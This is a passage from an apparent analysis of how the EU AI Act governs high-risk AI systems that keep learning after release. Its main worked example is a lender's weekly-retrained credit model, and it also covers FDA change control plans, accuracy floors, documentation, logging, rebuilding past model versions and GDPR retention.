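The third condition appears only in the recital, and recitals help courts interpret a law but do not add binding rules to it. A provider could therefore argue that it only has to declare a change, not assess it. That argument would probably fail, because Annex IV separately requires test reports on pre-determined changes. The European Union's 2026 amendments rewrote Article 43(3) but did not change the exception or point 2(f).

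### What counts as continuing to learn

The Act does not define the phrase, but Recital 128, as the European Commission reproduces it, explains "learn" as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Online learning clearly fits, and Schnurr uses it as his example. He notes that a system's performance may change because of user interactions or feedback from its surroundings. The exception can cover such changes, on his account, if the provider anticipated and assessed them and they stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

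Scheduled retraining is harder to classify. Suppose an engineer collects new data, starts a training run and installs the result. On a narrow reading, the engineer has changed the system, and the system has not adapted automatically. On a wider reading, the system includes its training process, so it learns from new outcomes no matter who starts the run.

Many real processes fall in between. For example, a scheduler might start the lender's training run every Monday, a script might run the tests, and an analyst might then approve the new version. If the analyst's approval took the system outside the exception, the lender could qualify again by removing the approval step. That would give providers a reason to remove human checks, which would fit badly with the rest of the Act and is a good reason to prefer the wider reading.

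Article 15(4), which uses the same phrase, also supports this reading. If a system continues to learn, its provider must limit feedback loops, in which the system's outputs shape the data it later receives or learns from. A credit model retrained every week has such a loop, because it learns only from the applicants it approved. If "continue to learn" covers that model in Article 15(4), it should cover it in Article 43 too.

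The word "adaptiveness" does not settle whether the narrow reading is correct. Recital 12 links it to self-learning capabilities that let a system change while in use, which resembles the narrow reading. But the word comes from the definition of an AI system, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. That definition only determines which systems fall under the Act, and Article 43(4) doesn't use the word.

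Both readings can lead to the same result, because under Article 3(23) a change that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment is not a substantial modification, whether or not the system continues to learn. If planning alone is enough, the exception in Article 43(4) might seem redundant. Perhaps its use is to provide certainty, since a provider that meets its stricter conditions does not have to argue about how precisely it "foresaw" a change. The lender should therefore write its plan to meet those conditions. If an authority then decides that scheduled retraining is not continued learning, the same plan is good evidence that the lender foresaw the retraining.

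A similar distinction is needed for systems whose parameters are fixed but whose stored data changes. Adding a face to a watch-list does not change how the system compares faces, so it is hard to call this learning. An assistant that writes notes on past cases and consults them in later ones is closer to the recital's description.

### A procedure and its limits

Article 43(4) refers to pre-determined "changes to the high-risk AI system and its performance". No learning system could qualify if this meant its exact future parameters, because those depend on future data. A lender that knew in 2028 which parameters the data of 2030 would produce could install them in 2028 and would not need the system to keep learning.

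What a provider can fix in advance is how the system gets from one version to the next and which versions are acceptable. Let θ_t stand for the current parameters, D_t for the newly arrived data, U for the update procedure and S for the set of versions that pass the declared tests. Then

θ_{t+1} = U(θ_t, D_t) if U(θ_t, D_t) is in S, and θ_{t+1} = θ_t otherwise.

The provider declares U and S at the initial assessment. It does not yet know D_t, so it cannot know θ_{t+1}, but it knows that any released version will have passed the tests.

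Point 2(f), on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, fits this interpretation. It requires a detailed description of the pre-determined changes, together with the technical solutions adopted to ensure the system's "continuous compliance" with the high-risk requirements. Such solutions would be unnecessary if the provider already knew the system's final state. Article 3(18) also supports this interpretation because it defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and a provider can commit to keeping that ability within a range.

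Online learning makes the limits harder to enforce, because there is no pause between versions in which to run tests. One solution is to let a copy of the model learn while the tested version makes the decisions, and to swap them once the copy has passed the tests. This amounts to very frequent scheduled retraining. Another is to limit the outputs. For example, if a system controls the pressure in a water network and learns from each minute's sensor readings, a fixed rule can override any setting outside, say, 2 to 6 bar, whatever the model has learned. A provider could also limit how far the parameters may move from their assessed values. This is easy to program but gives weaker protection, since a small change in the parameters can greatly change some outputs.

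The plan has to exist "at the moment of the initial conformity assessment". Tightening the limits later is harmless, because the original plan already allowed everything that the tighter one allows. If the lender instead widens them, for example by deciding in 2030 to use applicants' bank transactions, that change falls outside the exception, and the lender has to work out whether it is a substantial modification. If it is, the lender must do a new assessment, but it can presumably declare a new plan at the same time, because the modified system counts as a new system and its first assessment should count as an initial one.

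### Testing a change before it happens

Point 2(g) of Annex IV requires dated and signed test reports, including reports on pre-determined changes. Since the lender cannot yet test the version it will release in June 2030, it can instead test the procedure by running it on past data.

The lender could start with a model trained on data up to the end of 2023 and run the weekly procedure through 2024 to 2027 as if it were live, which gives 208 simulated updates. Each update would use only the outcomes known by that date. The lender can record how many updates passed the tests, how accuracy changed and whether any group of applicants fared worse. It should also feed the procedure some bad data, for example a week in which a payment fault marks 200 good borrowers as defaulters, and check that the tests catch it. A replay can't show how the procedure would perform in a recession unlike anything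 in those four years, and the lender should state this limit in its documentation.

The lender has to cover more than accuracy, because point 2(f) refers to all the relevant requirements for high-risk systems. For instance, each week's training data must meet the data-governance rules. Few lenders will have staff examine 52 data sets a year by hand, so most will need automatic checks for missing fields, duplicates and sudden changes in the mix of applicants.

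*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. A promise to "retrain the model periodically to maintain performance" is surely too vague, since it would cover almost any change. At the other extreme, a provider that committed to an exact number of training examples each week would fail to follow its plan the first time applications fell.

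### How medical regulators handle declared changes

Medical devices offer the best precedent. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises devices before sale, and a manufacturer must generally apply again if it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get future changes authorised together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which is not binding, divides the plan into three parts.

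The first part describes the planned modifications. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A typical example is retraining on new data from the same patient population and with the same type of input. The manufacturer also states how often updates will happen, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every device will get the same update or each hospital will get its own.

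The second part, the protocol for making the changes, covers the collection of new data, the retraining method, the tests and the release procedure. Test data must stay separate from the data used to develop the model. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and compares each modified version with both the original device and the last modified version. If an update fails and the manufacturer cannot fix the problem, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the update. The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has criteria or a plan for going back to an earlier version.

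In the third part, the manufacturer assesses the impact of the changes. It weighs the benefits and risks of each modification, including the risk of unintended bias, then considers how the modifications affect one another and what their combined effect would be. This last step matters for learning systems because changes that are acceptable individually can interact badly.

A manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan risks legal action, including seizure of the product. Changing the plan generally requires a new application. The FDA is willing to consider plans with automatic updates but calls this an evolving area. It suggests that manufacturers set boundaries, or "guardrails", on what such updates can change.

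The FDA reissued its guidance in August 2025. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, the newer version keeps the same three parts, and an authorised plan still does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

One company has used its plan to update Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original device's targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without it that it correctly clears). The company kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. Before release,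 it also checked that the new version was not inferior to the previous one in subgroups of patients.

Such plans are still uncommon. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan. About 31 of the 43 plans (72%) reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. The researchers called the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and concluded that unidentified barriers remain.

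*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share. Of the 168 devices it covers, all authorised in 2024, it lists 28 (16.7%) with plans, and more than half of those 28 are in radiology. The two counts are hard to reconcile. If both were complete, 2023 and 2025 together would account for only 15 plans, which seems too few given that the FDA finalised its guidance in December 2024. The two teams probably selected devices or identified plans in different ways. In both counts, at least five out of six devices had no plan.

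There is also little experience with devices that learn continuously. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising adaptive medical AI, notes that manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation, and that even pre-authorised changes need controlled validation. The American precedent is therefore useful mainly for scheduled retraining, and offers much less evidence that regulators can supervise a system that updates itself after every case.

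EU medical device law has no close equivalent to the AI Act's exception for changes declared in advance. While the Act was still a draft, von Mühlenen, Haase and Doorn explained in *Europe's Regulatory Approach to Continuous Learning AI* that notified bodies certify AI in a fixed state under the EU's medical device regulations, which contain no specific provisions for continuous learning. Notified bodies had to review a retrained system whenever its maker had substantially changed it. The three researchers hoped that the draft exception would reduce repeated reviews.

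The Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together national device authorities, has published guidance that covers software changes. It includes examples of significant and non-significant changes and a flowchart for deciding between them. Schnurr thinks the Commission could learn from this format when it writes its guidelines on the AI Act. However, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the guidance applies only to devices that still rely on certificates issued under the older device laws. For other devices, notified bodies and manufacturers, through their own quality systems, deal with changes case by case.

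The 2026 amendments keep medical devices within the AI Act's high-risk rules, so from August 2028 many AI devices will have to comply with both the Act and medical device law. Article 43(4) only removes the need for a new assessment under the Act, so a manufacturer that has declared a change in advance may still need its notified body to review it under device law.

### A plan for the credit model

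The lender can borrow the structure of these medical plans. A short version might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the lender declares |
|---|---|
| Permitted data | Repayment outcomes from its own consumer loans of up to €20,000 over the past three years, with the same input fields as at the assessment |
| Update rule | One retraining a week, with the same type of model, objective and training code |
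| Tests before release | AUC, predicted against actual defaults, and error rates by age group, all on loans that no version has trained on |
| Performance limits | AUC of at least 0.75 and no more than 0.005 below the previous version; predicted defaults within 10% of actual defaults; a gap of at most 7 percentage points between the shares of good borrowers under 30 and over 30 that the model wrongly flags |
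| Rollback | The lender keeps every released version, can restore one within an hour, and stops further updates after a breach until staff have found the cause |

The test on predicted defaults is there because AUC measures only ranking. The limit on the age gap would block the update described earlier, which doubled that gap to 10 points.

The tests need enough data to detect a loss in AUC of 0.005, the most that the plan tolerates. If the lender reserves a fifth of its loans for testing, a year's lending yields 10,400 test loans, about 416 of which end in default. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.78 measured on that sample has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 0.014, almost three times the tolerated loss. Scoring both versions on the same loans removes much of this error, because an unusual batch of borrowers tends to affect both scores similarly.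 The lender should work out how much error remains before it settles on a limit of 0.005.

Reusing the same test loans is also a problem, because if the lender tries 52 candidate versions on them, some may pass because they happen to suit those loans. The FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will prevent this. The lender can reduce this risk by replacing the oldest test loans with new ones, since it receives new outcomes every week.

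Rollback also has limits. Restoring last week's version works well if this week's training data was faulty. But suppose a rise in interest rates has changed who defaults, and the current version's AUC has fallen to 0.745 while the assessed version scores only 0.735 on the same loans. Rolling back would make the decisions worse, so the plan should hand the problem to people, who may have to redesign the model and assess it again, or stop using it for a while.

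### When every update passes

Suppose each weekly update lowers the AUC by 0.002. Every update passes the test against the previous version, which allows a loss of 0.005. After k updates the AUC is 0.78 − 0.002k, so it reaches the floor of 0.75 after 15 updates, in less than four months. By then the model correctly orders about 1,150 fewer of the 38,400 pairs of defaulters and good borrowers than at the start. The floor would block the 16th update, which would lower the AUC to 0.748.

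Without the floor, the decline could continue, and the AUC would be 0.676 after 52 updates. If each update lost the full 0.005, the AUC would be 0.52 after a year, hardly better than random scoring, even though every update had passed its tests. Statisticians call the same problem in drug trials biocreep. Each new drug is only slightly worse than the last, but eventually the newest may be no better than a placebo.

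The difference between the two tests is easy to express. Let A_0 be the AUC at the assessment and A_k the AUC after k updates. A test that allows a loss of δ against the previous version guarantees only that

A_k ≥ A_0 − kδ,

and this guarantee gets weaker every week. A test that allows a total loss of Δ against the assessed baseline guarantees that

A_k ≥ A_0 − Δ

for any number of updates. In the lender's plan, δ is 0.005 and Δ is 0.03.

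The lender still needs the weekly test against the previous version. If the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.752 in one week, the new version would remain above the floor, but the test would catch the sudden drop, which would suggest corrupted data or a programming error.

"Baseline" can mean either the score of 0.78 recorded at the assessment or the assessed version itself, which the lender can run again on current loans. A plan should use both. Suppose lending conditions have become harder to predict, and on this year's outcomes the assessed version scores 0.74 and the new version 0.76. The new version is 0.02 below the recorded score, which helps the lender judge whether the system is still accurate enough. It is also 0.02 above the assessed version on the same loans, which helps the lender judge whether retraining has improved the system. If the lender rejected every version scoring below 0.775,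 it would keep the less accurate model.

Comparing with the assessed version also makes losses easier to detect. With the same number of test loans, an accumulated loss of 0.03 is much easier to distinguish from noise than a single loss of 0.002.

The choice of test also affects whether the exception applies. If the plan limited only the weekly loss, the lender would have declared each step without assessing where 52 steps might lead, and it could hardly claim to have pre-determined a model with an AUC of 0.676. With a floor, the lender can say that its assessment covered every permitted version, provided it has shown that a model at the floor would still comply. By setting the floor at 0.75, the lender commits itself to the view that this is an appropriate level of accuracy for a credit model under Article 15. It should be able to defend that figure as well as the 0.78 it measured.

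### Very broad limits and periodic reviews

Wider limits mean fewer new assessments, so providers have a reason to declare the widest limits they can. For example, the lender might set its floor at 0.60 and reserve the right to use any data about applicants and any type of model.

Article 43(4) gives the lender less freedom than this suggests. In the earlier example, a model whose only input was whether an applicant was heavily indebted reached an AUC of about 0.60, and the lender would have to show that an equally crude model was accurate enough for credit decisions. It would also have to produce test reports for the changes it declared, and nobody can test "any type of model". The FDA similarly says that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of modifications, and on that principle a provider that wanted wider limits would need to do more tests.

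The weakness is that nobody outside the lender has to check the evidence before release. An FDA reviewer reads a manufacturer's plan and can refuse to authorise it, whereas the lender assesses its own plan, and there is not yet a harmonised standard on accuracy for that assessment. An authority might first see the plan years later, after a complaint. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to adopt a delegated act requiring notified bodies to assess credit scoring and other Annex III uses, but the Commission would have to consider whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work. Guidelines setting out the minimum contents of a change plan would be quicker and cheaper.

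Schnurr proposes periodic reviews in case lenient treatment of individual updates undermines the rules. These reviews would be most useful for small updates that the provider never declared, and for plans that limit each step but not the total change. A review adds less if the plan has a floor tied to the assessed baseline, because the weekly tests already measure the accumulated loss.

It could still find changes that the declared limits do not measure. Suppose every update leaves the AUC at 0.78 but reverses the decision for 1% of applicants, or 20 of the 2,000 who apply each week. If each update affected a random 1%, the 52nd version would decide roughly 650 applications a week, about a third, differently from the assessed version. In practice the number would be lower, because the same borderline applicants would often switch back and forth. But the lender could still end up approving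 noticeably different people without breaching any limit on accuracy. A person would have to check who those people are to judge whether the change matters.

An annual review would cost the lender little. It already keeps the assessed version and scores current loans with it, so the main extra cost is staff time to study the differences. A vendor of recruitment software would pay much more if it had 200 customers and retrained a separate version for each on that customer's own applicants. It would have to carry out 200 reviews a year, many of them on versions that had hardly changed.

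A review triggered by the amount of change would therefore be better than one held on a fixed date. The lender could commit to a review when its AUC falls to 0.765, halfway to the floor, or when a new version's decisions differ from the assessed version's on more than 10% of test applications. At a loss of 0.002 a week, the AUC would reach the first trigger after eight updates, leaving seven weeks to find the cause before it reaches the floor. A provider whose model stayed close to the assessed version would have no extra work.

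## Technical documentation and logs for a model with many versions

By January 2038, the lender will have retrained its credit model weekly for ten years, producing about 520 versions. If an authority then investigates a loan refusal from 2031, it will need to know which version scored the applicant, how the lender tested that version and what data that version was trained on.

The Act distinguishes between technical documentation, which the provider writes to show how the system meets the requirements, and logs, which are records of events that the system generates automatically while it runs. Article 18 covers the documentation, and Article 19 covers the logs. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which turns the Act into a list of compliance checks, mistakenly attributes the duty to keep logs to Article 18.

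### The technical file

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. The documentation must contain at least the items in Annex IV and demonstrate compliance clearly enough for authorities and notified bodies to assess it. Under the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, small and medium-sized firms and "small mid-caps" may use a simplified form, which the Commission must produce.

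The Act sets no interval for updating the technical documentation. Recital 71, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes, says only that it should stay up to date "appropriately throughout the lifetime of the system". A lender that releases a new version every Monday would do best to finish documenting each version before it goes live.

Weekly retraining complicates four of the items in Annex IV. Point 1(a) requires the documentation to state the system's version, "reflecting its relation to previous versions". Usually this is simple, because version 214 replaces version 213. But if version 215 proves faulty and the lender restores version 212, the numbers no longer show which version each new one came from. A model trained from scratch depends only on its own training data, while one that starts from the previous parameters also depends on every version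 before it. The entry should therefore name the version that each new one started from, if any.

Point 2(d) requires, where relevant, datasheets on the training data, covering its origin, scope and main characteristics, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it. The lender trains on the last three years of repayment outcomes, so two successive training sets share 155 of their 156 weeks. One general datasheet with a short weekly supplement (dates, number of loans, default rate, records removed) would cover them. The general datasheet will still go out of date, because the origin of the data will change completely even if nobody edits the code. From the second year, loans that the model helped to approve start to replace those that the lender granted by its previous method, and by the end of the fourth year they fill the three-year window.

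Point 2(g) requires the file to include "all" the signed test reports, which suggests that the lender should keep reports on candidates that failed as well as on those it released. Without the reports on failures, an inspector can't tell whether the procedure rejects one candidate in a hundred or one in three. Someone has to sign each weekly report and take responsibility for it, which makes the process slightly harder to automate fully. An online learner never pauses for a signature, so its provider would have to sign reports on the update procedure and on tests run at fixed intervals.

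Under point 6, the file must also describe the "relevant changes made by the provider" during the system's life. This probably includes changes an online learner makes to itself, because the provider designed it to make them, though a provider might argue otherwise. Readers can compare this description with the plan for changes declared elsewhere in the file. The word "relevant" leaves the provider some discretion over detail. The lender could give each version one row in a table and write a full explanation only for versions that change the code, the input fields or the limits. If it described every retraining at the same length, readers could miss the three important changes among 517 routine entries.

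### What counts as a version

The Act does not define "version". When a model is retrained on a schedule, each retrained model is clearly a new version. It is less clear what counts as a version when a model learns from a sensor reading every second, because its parameters change 86,400 times a day, or about 31.5 million times a year.

If the provider counted each setting of the model's parameters as a version, the technical documentation would be impossible to write. The provider could instead use "version" only for what people specify: the code, the update procedure and the limits. But then the system might stay at "version 4.2" for two years while its behaviour changed considerably, and the documentation would not help explain a particular output.

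A two-part version label solves most of this problem. In "4.2 / 1,904,331", the first part changes when someone changes the design, and the second counts the updates since then. The technical file describes version 4.2, and the logs record the update count at each output. Point 1(a) seems to allow this, since the label shows how each state of the model relates to earlier ones.

The logging rules raise the same problem. Article 12 requires a level of "traceability" appropriate to the system's purpose, but the Act never defines the word, as *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out. A draft European standard on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, would define it as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction would have to be detailed enough for the provider or an authority to verify that the system operated within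 its intended purpose and "in conformity with the version placed on the market".

If that last phrase were taken literally, every retrained model would fail, because the version the lender put into service in 2028 is only the first of its 520. The final standard should specify a comparison with the first version plus the changes that the provider declared.

Stored data needs a version label too. For remote biometric identification, Article 12(3) requires logs to record the reference database against which the system checked each input. If staff edit a watch-list daily, the log has to identify the version used for each check, not just the list's name, because a person matched on Tuesday may not have been on Monday's list.

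### Whether arriving data is training data

Article 10 requires a provider's training, validation and testing data sets to be relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose, and as complete and error-free as possible. This requirement may not cover data that arrives after release.

Two passages suggest that it does not. Article 10(1) requires systems to be "developed on the basis of" suitable data sets, which seems to describe work done before release. Article 17(1)(f) requires the provider's quality management system to cover data operations performed "before and for the purpose of" placing the system on the market or putting it into service.

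The case for including later data is stronger. Article 3(29) defines training data as data used for fitting a system's learnable parameters, with no limit in time. The legislators could have added one, as they did in Article 3(32), which ties testing data to confirming performance "before" release. Article 10(2)(f) also requires providers to examine data for bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", and that influence mostly occurs once a system is in use. If later data were exempt, a provider could pass its assessment with excellent data from 2027 and then let the system learn from data of any quality.

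It remains unclear what counts as the "data set" when data never stops arriving, since a single repaid loan can't be representative on its own. Article 10(3) allows a combination of data sets to meet the quality criteria together, so the lender can judge representativeness over its three-year window and check each week's 1,000 new outcomes only for errors and sudden changes. An online learner could use a moving window in the same way, with automatic checks on each record. Either way, the lender's data has no outcomes for the applicants it refused. Article 10(2)(h) requires the lender to identify such gaps where they prevent compliance, and to work out how to address them.

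A purchased system that learns on the customer's premises is a harder case. Each new record is input data when it arrives and becomes training data when the system learns from it. Under Article 26(4), a deployer that controls the input data must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative. The vendor remains responsible for the training data, though it may never see any of it. The vendor's best option is to build data checks into the software so that the system does not learn from any batch that fails them.

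### Ten years for the file and six months for logs

Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical documentation available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. A new version doesn't restart the period unless it is a substantial modification, which legally makes it a new system. If the lender puts its system into service in January 2028, the period ends in January 2038, a few weeks after the lender releases its December 2037 version and eleven months before that version's first loans have outcomes. If the system is still running when the period ends, the duty to keep the documentation up to date implies that the lender can't discard it, but Article 18 doesn't require the lender to keep it after the system stops running.

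Logs have a much shorter minimum retention period. Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) must each keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to post-market monitoring, and to monitoring by the deployer. An authority can demand access to the provider's logs with a reasoned request.

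The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for credit decisions. If the lender approves a loan on 1 March 2029, the minimum period ends around 1 September, but the lender doesn't learn whether the borrower has defaulted until 1 March 2030. If it deleted its logs after six months, it would lose the original record for roughly half of the 52,000 loans still awaiting an outcome.

The lender could score those applicants again if it still had their details and the right version of the model. But the new scores would not show whether an employee had overridden the model, or whether a fault had given the model the wrong income. To compare a full year of predictions with their outcomes, the lender needs logs going back two years, or about 208,000 entries. These take up little storage, and two years is easier to defend than six months as a period "appropriate to the intended purpose".

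CEN's draft would similarly require providers of systems that could cause irreversible harm to keep logs until someone could identify the harm and attribute it.

Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the technical documentation and logs as part of the records they already maintain under financial services law. The Act doesn't specify whether this also replaces the ten-year and six-month periods. The wording concerns where the records belong, so a bank should assume that both minimums still apply. A software company that sells credit models to banks is not a financial institution, so it follows the ordinary rules.

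Financial records may not contain what an investigator of a model needs. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* notes that their level of detail was not designed for tracing the causes of an AI system's decision. For example, the EU's rules on information-technology risk in finance, which Springlex's *Article 12 Logging* (2024) reproduces, require firms to set a retention period for logs based on the logs' purpose, but that purpose is protection against intrusion and misuse of data. A bank could have a record of who logged in to its scoring server on 1 March but not of which of its model's 520 versions was running.

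### Rebuilding a past version

Repeating a decision is much easier than repeating the training that led to it. In f(x; θ, M), a decision depends on the applicant's details x, the parameters θ, any stored data M, and the code that combines them. If the lender saved θ, it doesn't need the training data to repeat the decision. At 10 megabytes per version, 520 versions take up 5.2 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

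Annex IV does not expressly require a provider to keep old parameters, although *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* includes the reproducibility of past system states among its checks. The lender should save every version anyway, because it can't reproduce an applicant's score from a written description of the model.

Saving every state of the sensor model would take 864 gigabytes a day. Its provider could save one snapshot each midnight and replay the updates from there. If d_i is the record used in update i, and U is the update procedure, the state after update t−1 is

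θ_t = U(… U(U(θ_s, d_s), d_{s+1}) …, d_{t−1}),

where θ_s is the saved snapshot. To recover the model as it stood at three in the afternoon, an engineer would:

1. load the midnight snapshot
2. install the versions of the code and software libraries that were running that day
3. restore the state of the random number generator, if the updates use one
4. feed in the 54,000 logged records in their original order
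5. compare the result with a fingerprint that the system logged at the time

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from the parameters, and it changes if any of them changes. The provider can use it to show that the rebuilt model is the one that was running. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) argues that investigators of a serious incident need this kind of proof of which version was running, and that the Act refers to such proof only indirectly and does not define it.

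Most of what is needed is ordinary good practice. For repeatable evaluations, *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues, 2025) recommends fixing random seeds, which are the starting values for a program's random number generator. It also recommends recording code and library versions, and giving each data set an identifier that links it to the raw data and processing steps. For an online learner, the seed alone is not enough, because the generator's state changes as the system runs.

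The order of the records matters as well. Take a very simple online learner that estimates a default rate θ and, after each outcome y (1 for default, 0 for repayment), moves a tenth of the way towards it:

θ ← θ + 0.1(y − θ)

If the estimated risk starts at 4%, a default followed by a repayment raises it to 13.6% and then lowers it to 12.24%. The same two outcomes in the opposite order lower it to 3.6% and then raise it to 13.24%. If several machines process records at once and the log has only timestamps to the nearest second, the provider may be unable to recover the model even with every record. Logging a sequence number for each update prevents this.

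Some differences are harder to prevent. Computers round when they do arithmetic, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) can differ in the last digit, and different processors may add the same numbers in a different order. The error is negligible at first, but over thousands of updates it can grow enough to move an applicant across the cut-off. Outside data can also change, as when a credit bureau corrects its files and overwrites the values the model learned from. Taking snapshots more often limits both problems because each replay is shorter. The provider should also practise rebuilding a few past states each year, because missing software libraries become much harder to find over time.

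### Storage limits and erasure requests

A replay requires the original records, and many of them concern identifiable people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets firms keep personal data only as long as their purposes require, and gives people a right to have it erased in some circumstances. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves these rules in place. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026) compares the two laws and finds that they mostly support each other, for example on documentation. One tension it identifies is that the AI Act requires complete data sets, while the GDPR requires firms to process no more personal data than necessary.

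On log retention, each law makes an exception for the other. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless data-protection law provides otherwise, while the GDPR's right to erasure does not apply to data that a firm needs to meet a legal obligation. The lender can probably refuse to erase a log entry within the first six months, since the GDPR sets no shorter period for it. After that, it has to justify each further month by the system's purpose, such as the need to wait a year for outcomes, and the chance that the data might be useful some day is not enough.

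The ten-year retention period in Article 18 applies to the documentation. Annex IV requires this to include a general description of the training data, not the data itself. Article 18 therefore doesn't require the lender to keep individual borrowers' records for ten years, and the lender can't use it to justify doing so.

| Record | Personal data? | Suggested retention |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and fingerprint of each version | Usually not | At least ten years, and while the system is in use |
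| Datasheets and signed test reports | No, if they contain only totals | The same |
| Log of each decision, with the version that made it | Yes | Two years |
| Repayment records used for training | Yes | Until they leave the three-year window |

The drawback is that the lender will be able to repeat old decisions but not old training runs. If it kept a fingerprint of each deleted training set, it could later show that a surviving copy is genuine, but no one can recover the data from the fingerprint.

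Suppose a former borrower successfully demands erasure of her data. Her repayment outcome may have been in as many as 156 successive training sets. Once the lender deletes it, no one can reproduce any of those versions exactly by retraining, though the saved parameters still work. The current model stops depending on her record at the next weekly retraining, provided the lender trains it from scratch.

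In an online learner, the influence of her record remains after the record is gone. In the simple learner above, each update shrinks the influence of earlier records by a tenth, so about 0.5% of her record's influence remains after 50 more updates. More complicated models have no such formula. The provider could return to a snapshot from before her record arrived and replay all the other records since then. The resulting model could replace the current one, but it would not have made any of the past decisions, so the provider would still need the old model to explain past outputs.

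Neither law specifies whether erasing a person's data includes removing its effect on a model's parameters. The answer should depend on the model. A scoring formula with 30 coefficients, fitted to 150,000 loans, reveals almost nothing about any one borrower. Some models store their training cases and compare each new applicant with them, so keeping a snapshot of such a model means keeping the borrowers' data.

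### The draft logging standards

Two standards on logging are in preparation. The international one, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), covers logging for AI systems in general. CEN's draft builds on that technical foundation and adds the link to the Act that can create a presumption of compliance (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). Neither was finished by June 2026, though the international draft had reached its final stage and CEN's had gone out for consultation. CEN plans to publish its standard at the end of May 2027, about six months before the date that *Agentic process evidence* (2026) gives for the start of the logging duties for Annex III systems.

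Under the ISO/IEC draft, routine operation, automated monitoring or human oversight can trigger logging, as can software errors, unusual inputs, signs of bias and model drift. Log entries should follow the order of events where technically feasible. In the technical documentation, the provider must justify which events it logs and how precise the timestamps are. The documentation must also include the data retention policy and specify what happens if something fails, such as when the log runs out of memory.

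VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a German engineering association's summary of the drafts, adds that providers should keep logs long term only if they are needed for legal or regulatory purposes. Firms may share logs with third parties only if the recipient can guarantee secure storage and later deletion.

For a changing model, the most useful item in the ISO/IEC draft is the status snapshot, which may include the state of the model. The draft makes snapshots optional (logs "can include" them), so a provider that wants to be able to rebuild past states will have to decide to record them. It should keep them in the technical file, where they are less likely to be deleted once the six-month minimum for keeping logs has passed.

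### Documentation in practice

Wang and colleagues surveyed 185 people in 24 EU countries who work in teams that build machine-learning products. Asked which data-quality problems they face, 41% chose lack of documentation (95% confidence interval 34–48%). The only more common answer was missing values, at 43%.

The researchers started recruiting in November 2024 by asking contacts at more than 50 organisations to pass the survey on, so the sample is not random. Nearly 30% of respondents worked for organisations with over 1,000 employees, which tend to have more compliance staff. Many of the respondents' systems are probably not high-risk, and the researchers did not ask about retrained models in particular. We therefore can't use the results to estimate how many providers would fail Article 11, but they do suggest that poor documentation was common before the high-risk duties took effect.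 Weekly versions can only make documentation harder to keep up to date.

Wang and colleagues observe that reconstructing documentation afterwards is costly and often leaves gaps, so they recommend tools that collect the evidence automatically as data and models pass through the normal process. The evidence can be recorded on cards, which are short standard forms that describe a model or data set. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) proposed four cards based on the draft Act, for the use case, the data, the model and its operation. This division suits a changing system because the lender's use-case card might stay the same for years while the data and model cards get a new version every week.

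The *Industrial AI Robustness Card* applies the idea to time series, which are measurements taken in sequence, such as sensor readings. The card records the model and data versions, drift tests, the model's uncertainty and its results under simulated faults, and links these to articles of the Act. Windmann and colleagues tried it on a model that forecasts penicillin concentration in a simulated fermentation tank. The software fills in the card automatically, in a form that people and machines can read, and a chart compares the current model with its past versions.

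One simulated example, run by the card's designers, is weak evidence that the card would work in a factory or a bank. Windmann and colleagues say that the card alone is not sufficient for a high-risk system. They list points 5 to 8 of Annex IV among its omissions. Of these, a provider with 520 versions most needs point 6, which covers changes through the lifecycle. The card also does not cover the governance of personal data.

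Their experience with the workload is more encouraging. They spent most of their effort organising the data and test scenarios at the start, and producing the card afterwards was fairly simple. If the lender's staff instead spent four hours writing up each version by hand, 520 versions would take 2,080 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

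## What deployers and affected people must be told when a model changes

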